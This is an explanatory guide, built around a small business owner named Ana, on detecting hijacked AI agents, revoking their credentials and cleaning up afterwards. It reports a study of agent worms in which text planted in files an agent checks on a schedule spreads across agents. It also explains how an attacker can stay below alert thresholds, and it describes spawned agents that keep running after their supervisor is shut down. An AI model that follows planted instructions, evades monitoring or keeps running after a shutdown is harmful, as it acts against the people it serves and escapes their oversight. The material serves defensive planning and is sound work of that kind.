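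Other studies do publish detection and false-alarm rates. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested two ordinary security tools against attacks that alter what an agent stores about itself. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) looked for agents that failed at their tasks, which differs from looking for hijacked agents but raises the same statistical problem.

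| Detector | What it examines | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Changed files | 52 of 55 attacks (95%) | 32 of 60 normal runs (53%) |
| Falco | System calls | 43 of 55 attacks (78%) | 21 of 60 normal runs (35%) |
| Combined detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* | Internal signals and text | 63.2% of failures | 10% of successful runs |

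AIDE and Falco raised false alarms only when an agent had changed its own stored state during normal work, which healthy agents do all the time, for example when they save a note. Both tools also have to run on the agent's own machine, so only Ben can use them. The same is true of the method in *When Agents Go Rogue*, which looks for unusual activations inside the model. Ana can ask Ben whether he uses a method like these, but her own detector can only check his agent's messages.

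### Why most alerts are false

Even a much better detector than these would disappoint Ana, because malicious requests are rare. Suppose that 10 of the 52,000 requests she receives each year are malicious, and that her detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, a far lower false-alarm rate than those in the table.

The detector catches 9.5 of the 10 malicious requests on average. It also flags 1% of 51,990 honest requests, or about 520. Ana gets roughly 530 alerts, and fewer than 2% of them are real. In general, if b is the share of requests that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

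share of alerts that are real = (b × d) ÷ [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

When b is tiny, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. With perfect detection, Ana would get one more real alert every two years, and real alerts would still make up less than 2% of the total. To make half of her alerts real, she would have to cut false alarms to about 1 in 5,500 honest requests.

When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Security specialists call overlooking this the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Abbasi and colleagues found the same effect in detectors of hijacked agents. One detector scored 0.879 on a common measure of accuracy, meaning it would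 rank a random attacked run above a random clean one 87.9% of the time. Yet if attackers had hijacked 2% of runs, only 7.6% of its alerts would have been real. A published monitor called AlignmentCheck scored 0.930, but only 9.6% of its alerts would have been real under the same assumption.

Ana would get about ten alerts a week. At ten minutes each, they would take 88 hours a year, which she might accept. The greater danger is that after 50 false alarms in a row she would dismiss the next alert without reading it.

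#### Screening fewer requests

She can improve the odds by using the detector only where a mistake would be expensive. If every contact sends two bills a week, as Ben does, she receives 2,080 bills a year. Suppose 8 of the 10 malicious requests are bills.

| What the detector screens | False-alarm rate | Alerts a year | Real alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 requests | 1% | 529 | 9.5 | 1.8% |
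| All 52,000 requests | 0.1% | 61 | 9.5 | 15% |
| Only the 2,080 bills | 1% | 28 | 7.6 | 27% |
| Only the 2,080 bills | 5% | 111 | 7.6 | 7% |

If Ana screens only bills, she gets about one alert every two weeks, and more than a quarter of the alerts are real. But the two malicious requests that aren't bills go unscreened. She may accept that if they concern delivery dates, but probably not if they could expose artwork for an unreleased product. In that case, she should also screen requests involving sensitive files.

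The last row shows that the improvement is fragile. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of all requests may wrongly flag far more than 1% of bills, because bills vary more than messages about proofs. Abbasi and colleagues found that changing only the mix of harmless runs could move the share of alerts that were real between 3.9% and 11.7%. Ana should therefore measure false alarms on her own past bills before she relies on a vendor's figure.

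#### Counting alerts for each contact

Ana can also look for clusters of alerts from the same contact. A hijacked agent is likely to send several malicious requests close together, while false alarms should be scattered across her contacts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest contact that sends 50 requests a week sets off one false alarm every two weeks on average. The chance of four or more in the same week is about 0.16%. With 20 such contacts, that would happen less than twice a year on average.

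If all 10 malicious requests came from Ben's agent in a single week, the detector would flag nine or ten of them. A rule that alerts Ana only when a contact reaches four flags in a week would almost certainly catch the hijacking and would cut her false alarms from 520 a year to one or two. Hugging Face also found its intruder by combining signals.

The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, and a software update would break that assumption. If Ben installed a new model, his honest agent could collect four flags in a morning. Ana could find out about the update with one phone call, which is much less work than checking hundreds of separate alerts.

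An attacker who sends one malicious request a week would stay below the limit, and one who needs only a single bill paid would have the money before the count reached two. Ana's agent therefore has to check each bill before it pays, though the weekly count can run in the background for dates and proofs.

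## Revoking a contact's access, and restoring it

Suppose Ben's agent collects its fourth flag of the week on a Thursday morning, and one of the flagged requests is a bill for a job Ana never ordered. She doesn't yet know whether an attacker has hijacked the agent, but it can keep acting while she finds out. Withdrawing its access, including any permissions it has passed on, is called revocation. Ana can do the work in this order:

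1. Freeze high-impact actions. Her gateway holds every payment, booking and file request from Ben's agent.
2. Withdraw the agent's credentials, both at her gateway and at outside services that accept them.
3. Cancel permissions it has passed on, such as the binder's access to the files for job 212.
4. Stop queued and half-finished tasks, including any that her own agent is doing at its request.
5. Quarantine whatever it wrote to shared files or to her agent's memory.
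6. Warn Ben and the contacts they share.

The freeze comes first because Ana can impose it without anyone's help and lift it easily if she is wrong. If a colleague is free, the warning should start at the same time, since Ben's agent may be billing his other customers too. Ana should phone rather than email, because a hijacked agent may be able to read and answer Ben's email. She shouldn't forward the suspicious message, because other people's agents might read the planted text in it.

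It is easy to miss running tasks when revoking a contact's access. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which someone shuts down a supervising agent, but the agents it started keep running unnoticed. They recommend that a shutdown automatically apply to every agent further down the chain, and that those agents have a time limit in case the shutdown signal fails. Withdrawing a permission should also interrupt any task already running under it, such as copying files for Ben's agent.

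### How a credential stops working

Many online services control programs' access through OAuth, a standard under which a program presents a token instead of its owner's password. A program often has an access token for opening a mailbox or folder and a refresh token for getting new access tokens when old ones expire.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard way to cancel a token. A program sends its credentials and the token to the server that issued the token. The server confirms that the token belongs to that program and then invalidates it. If the program cancels a refresh token and the server can revoke access tokens, the server should also invalidate the access tokens based on the same permission.

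This works well when somebody logs out or uninstalls an app. It is little help in a hijacking, because only the program that holds the token can ask to revoke it, and here that program is Ben's agent. Ana has to withdraw access through whatever controls each service gives her. In *Global Token Revocation*, Parecki (2026) proposes letting an outside party, such as a security tool, ask a server to revoke all of a user's tokens at once, but the proposal is still a draft.

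A cancelled token may also keep working. Some tokens are reference numbers that a service must look up with the issuer, which reports what the token permits and whether it is still valid. Others contain their permissions and expiry time, signed by the issuer. A service can check these without contacting the issuer, so it will accept a cancelled token until it expires.

In Entra ID, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, an attacker's existing access token can work for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026).

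The simplest remedy is to issue tokens that expire sooner, but programs then have to renew them more often, and work stops if a renewal fails. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

#### Notices instead of expiry

Microsoft's alternative is continuous access evaluation (CAE), in which Entra ID notifies services of events such as a disabled account or a changed password. In Insinuator's tests, SharePoint Online and Teams mostly cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange Online often took up to five minutes. The testers made only three measurements for each combination of service and event, and Microsoft warns that delays can reach 15 minutes.

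Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. Of the 740 Microsoft resources that Insinuator could check, 33 supported CAE. A program also has to request a CAE token, so an attacker with a stolen refresh token may be able to request an ordinary access token instead. CAE tokens can last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft relies on the notices to end access sooner. Only 7 of the 33 resources issued such long-lived tokens, but at those a missed notice would leave an attacker with access for more than a day.

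CAE doesn't support guest accounts, which companies commonly give to outsiders like Ben. Services also keep their own copies of some access rules, and Microsoft says a change to a user's group can take up to a day to reach them. If Ana's tiers were groups in Entra ID, moving Ben to a lower one on Thursday might have no effect until Friday, so she should revoke his sessions as well.

Support for revoking software's access is improving. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August post on using Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) to revoke the tokens of service principals, which are accounts for programs.

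Organisations can also send each other such notices. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final versions of the Shared Signals Framework, which covers how to deliver the notices, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which covers what they contain. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines notices for events such as a revoked session, a changed credential or a new risk level, and explicitly includes "robotic users". If Ben replaced his agent's key, his system could notify Ana's almost immediately.

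Both sides must have agreed to exchange notices, though, and Ben can't send one about a hijacking he hasn't noticed. Products may also need work before they are compatible. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) records that the working group took its compatibility rules back for changes in September. For agents that meet without a shared provider, Reid and colleagues find no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Current systems rely on short expiry times, which don't suit long-running agents well.

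### What each hour costs

The time an attacker has is the sum of three delays: how long Ana takes to detect the hijacking, how long she takes to decide what to do, and how long the credential works after that. If she measures them in hours, then:

loss ≤ daily cap × (detection + decision + expiry) ÷ 24

If detection takes 92 hours, the decision takes 4, and a payment service accepts the credential offline for another 24, the attacker has 120 hours, the five days assumed when pricing Ben's tier. At $2,000 a day, the attacker can take up to $10,000.

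| Detection | Decision | Expiry | Total | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 hours | 4 hours | 24 hours | 120 hours | $10,000 |
| 92 hours | 4 hours | 15 minutes | 96.25 hours | About $8,000 |
| 1 hour | 4 hours | 24 hours | 29 hours | About $2,400 |
| 1 hour | 4 hours | 15 minutes | 5.25 hours | About $440 |

Credentials that expire sooner reduce the loss by only a fifth if detection takes almost four days, but by more than four-fifths if detection takes an hour. In the last row, most of the remaining delay is the time Ana takes to decide. If her system withdrew the credential automatically, the largest loss would fall to about $100. Nipu and colleagues propose revocation by score, which could make the withdrawal automatic, but only if the hijacked agent fails a check.

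The formula assumes that the cap releases money evenly, at about $83 an hour. If the cap resets at midnight instead, the attacker can take $2,000 in the first minute, or $4,000 in a five-hour window that spans midnight. To make the formula hold, Ana's gateway could delay each payment until enough of the allowance has built up since the bill arrived. A $400 bill would then wait just under five hours.

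Two earlier precautions make the calculation less important for money. A gateway that looks up every token in Ana's own records can refuse Ben's agent immediately, without waiting for its token to expire. A cap of $2,000 in any seven days limits the loss to that amount for any window of up to a week. Speed still matters for files, because an agent can copy a customer list in seconds.

### Files that act later

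Blocking new requests from Ben's agent doesn't remove text it has already left behind. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, studied this danger in three open-source agent frameworks, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. Their software traced which stored material each framework feeds back to its model and found 31 places where an attacker could plant text that an agent would read later. In 26 of them, the text reached the model as part of a user's request, and in the other 5 it was part of the system's instructions. Models followed the planted text more often when it was in the user's request.

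The attack began with one message from an ordinary test account. An agent saved the harmful text in a file it checked on a schedule for work to do. At the next check, the agent read the file and passed the text on through a shared chat channel. The attack infected a chain of three agents in each framework, and another chain that crossed between frameworks, without any human action after the first message.

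GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both complied 100% of the time, but Zha and Wang don't say how many trials they ran. Both models are older, so the result doesn't show how newer models would respond.

In a test of permissions on one framework, turning off an agent's messaging stopped the worm from spreading but left the infection in the agent's files. Turning off file writing kept the infection out of the files but didn't stop the spread. So if Ana only blocks messages from Ben's agent, a note it left in her agent's files last week can still affect her agent next month. By then her agent would be using its own credentials, which she has no reason to revoke.

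#### A defence based on the order of events

Zha and Wang identify a sequence of three steps. Somebody writes tainted text to a file, a model later reads it, and the agent then takes a high-risk action. Each step may be permitted, and weeks may pass between them. Their defence, RTW-A, labels tainted material and breaks the sequence at a different point for each kind of storage.

| Where the text is | What the defence does |
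|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The agent can't change them while it is running |
| Ordinary files | The agent can't read a tainted file while it has high-risk permissions |
| Notes for a current task | They expire automatically after a set time |
| Long-term memory | New entries wait in a separate store until they pass fixed rules |
| Messages and web pages | The agent can read them, but high-risk actions are then blocked or need approval |

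The rules for long-term memory cover an entry's format, source, scope, authority and lifetime. They could allow "Job 212 is due on 3 May" but would reject an instruction about future payments. The model can suggest an entry but can't approve it.

Zha and Wang tested RTW-A in one framework, where it blocked all the demonstrated attacks. They report that ordinary work continued, but give no figures for delays or for legitimate actions it blocked. They also prove that a worm can't complete the sequence if the system controls every relevant read and action, keeps its labels between sessions, starts from a clean state and never lets the model remove a label. The proof follows fairly directly from those conditions, so the hard part is building software that meets them.

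Applied strictly, the last rule in the table would bring back many of the approvals that Ana's tiers were supposed to remove, because every message from Ben's agent is outside text. But Zha and Wang allow a fixed program to clear specific details. Ana's gateway could extract the details it already checks on a bill and pass only those to the part of the system that pays.

Ana should quarantine everything Ben's agent has written since the last date she has good reason to think the agent was uncompromised, along with any summaries her own agent made from that material. She should keep copies as evidence. She shouldn't ask her agent to read the notes and delete the suspicious ones, because planted text could influence it as it reads. It is safer to rebuild the useful facts from her own orders and payment records.

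### False alarms and sabotage

Freezing an honest contact has a cost, but it is often worth paying. Let p be the probability that Ben's agent is hijacked, L the loss a freeze would prevent, and C the cost of freezing it by mistake. A freeze makes sense when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a one-day freeze would either prevent a $2,000 loss or cost $50 in delays. The freeze is worthwhile if p is above about 2.4%. In the earlier detection example, 27% of alerts were real when Ana screened only bills, but 1.8% were real when she screened every request. One alert would therefore justify a freeze if she screened only bills, but not if she screened every request.

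Ana should hold Ben's requests at her gateway before she disables any accounts, because restoring an account takes time. Microsoft warns that SharePoint Online and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise a re-enabled account, and Exchange Online 35 to 40 minutes. Changes to proofs and ordinary delivery dates can continue if Ana reads them herself.

An attacker may also want Ana to revoke somebody's access. A rival printer could send her a false warning about Ben. Ben's hijacked agent could accuse her accountant's agent, because the accountant might otherwise notice the false bills. RFC 7009 limits this kind of sabotage by letting a program cancel only its own tokens. Systems that let outsiders request revocation would be faster in an emergency but easier to abuse. An earlier draft of the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lists "Malicious Subject Removal" among its security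 considerations.

A warning from one contact about another should trigger at most a short freeze on the accused contact's access, even if the warning has a valid signature. The freeze should expire unless Ana confirms the warning with the accused contact's principal. She should also limit how many freezes each contact can cause.

The same caution applies to warnings she sends. Ana can tell shared contacts that Ben's agent billed her for a job she hadn't ordered and that she has stopped its payments while he investigates, but she doesn't have enough evidence to say that Ben has been hacked. Reid and colleagues recommend agreeing on a joint response before an incident. They also note that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for stopping activity across a whole shared system. Ana's freeze affects only her own dealings, but she should still check that her contract with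 Ben allows her to delay payments and suspend jobs.

### What revocation can't undo

Revoking a contact's access prevents further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones. Reid and colleagues note that after two agents agree on a deal, the other side may start shipping goods, setting aside stock or hiring subcontractors. If Ben's hijacked agent booked a real print run through his binder, the binder may have bought materials in good faith and will expect someone to pay for them.

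Ana therefore needs a separate list of what has already happened. If a payment has gone out, she should call her bank immediately, because the money may be harder to recover once the recipient moves it. If a delivery date was changed, she can change it back as long as the van hasn't left. If a file was shared, she should assume that someone has kept a copy, change any passwords it contained and find out whether she has to notify her customers. She can ask Ben's agent to delete the file, but she can't rely on its confirmation if an attacker controls the reply.

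A delay before actions become final, which Reid and colleagues call a clearance period, can make some of them reversible. Suppose every payment waits 48 hours and Ana can cancel it during that time. If she detects a hijacking after 92 hours and takes another 4 to decide, only the payments requested in the first 48 hours will have gone out. At $2,000 a day, spread evenly, that limits the loss to $4,000. If she detects the hijacking within an hour, she can cancel everything.

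The waiting period also prevents harm from credentials that are slow to expire, as long as she keeps cancelling new requests. Most bills can wait two days, but a rush order might not be able to.

### Letting Ben's agent back in

Even if Ben's agent behaves well the morning after he confirms the hijacking, that is weak evidence that it is safe. Infections survived every restart in the AgentWorm tests described earlier. Ana should set four conditions before she restores any access.

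**Ben has found the cause.** If he doesn't know that the instructions came from the paper merchant's price list, his agent may read them again the next time it compares prices. He should be able to say what the agent read, when it first misbehaved and what he has changed. If he can't find the cause, he could rebuild the agent on a clean system and keep it away from outside documents until he knows more.

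**Both sides have cleaned their memory and files.** A backup is safe only if Ben made it before the planted text arrived, which may have been well before the first false bill. Ana has to clean her system too, because otherwise her agent could send the text back to Ben's.

**Ben has issued new keys.** Ben may not be able to tell whether the attacker copied the old ones. New keys also let Ana reject any leftover message signed with an old one. Ben should read her the new key's fingerprint over the phone, since a message from the old agent isn't reliable evidence that the new key is genuine.

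**The agent restarts in a lower tier.** It might discuss dates and proofs while Ana approves every bill and file. Ana should also reset the agent's score, or three years of good requests would immediately return it to its old tier.

The contact should stay in the lower tier for at least one full cycle of scheduled work. If Ben's agent prepares statements at the end of each month, a tainted file might have no effect until then, no matter how many clean requests come first. Afterwards, Ana can restore one permission at a time, starting with those easiest to reverse.

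She should explain these conditions to all her contacts in advance and apply them even to people she likes. The lower tier shouldn't be a punishment. Ben was a victim too, and if he lost her business for reporting a hijacking, he would have a reason to hide the next one.

### Rehearsing with a compromised test contact

Ana won't know whether these steps work until she tries them. Reid and colleagues recommend joint tests that include a deliberately compromised agent, because testing one agent alone can't reliably show how an attack spreads. Ana and Ben could create a test contact with the same tier as Ben's agent but no access to real money or customer data. If Ben can't take part, she can simulate his side, though the results will depend on her assumptions about how his agent works.

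The test contact behaves normally for a few days. Then, at a time Ana doesn't know, it starts sending bills for jobs that don't exist, passes a permission to a second test agent and leaves ten notes in shared files. The notes contain harmless marker phrases instead of malicious instructions. Ana does her usual work throughout, because she would probably catch more if she were watching for the attack.

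| Measure | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|
| Time from the first false request to the freeze | Detection or Ana's decision is too slow |
| Time until every service refuses the old credential | A service checks tokens offline or uses cached permissions |
| Passed-on permissions that still work | Ana's record of them is incomplete |
| Tasks that continue after the freeze | Nothing interrupts work in progress |
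| Markers that remain after cleaning | The quarantine missed copies or summaries |
| Time to reach Ben and shared contacts | Phone numbers are out of date or nobody is on call |
| Legitimate requests blocked | The freeze is too broad |
| Time to restore normal service | Backups or replacement keys aren't ready |

The test should continue until the next scheduled tasks have run. Otherwise, Ana might declare her agent clean the day before it reads one of the ten notes.

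#### What 60 successes prove

Suppose Ana revokes 60 test permissions and every one stops working. If each has the same probability p of surviving and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. At a true failure rate of 5%, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A system that fails one time in twenty could therefore still pass the whole test. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes the chance exactly 5%:

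p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Ana would need 299 trials without a failure to bring it down to 1%, and 2,995 to bring it down to 0.1%.

If Ben's agent held ten permissions and each had an independent 5% chance of surviving revocation, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one still worked.

Sixty repetitions of the same test may also be much weaker evidence than this calculation implies. If she sends all 60 tokens to a service that looks them up, she learns nothing about services that check tokens offline. She should vary the services, the kinds of permission and the times of day, and report results for each service separately. Even varied tests don't measure the success rate of an attacker who looks for the one service she missed.

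Software can revoke thousands of test tokens overnight, so Ana can get a good estimate of how often token revocation fails. A full rehearsal with people might happen twice a year, which is too rare to estimate a failure rate. After each rehearsal, she should record how long each step took and fix whatever went wrong before the next one.
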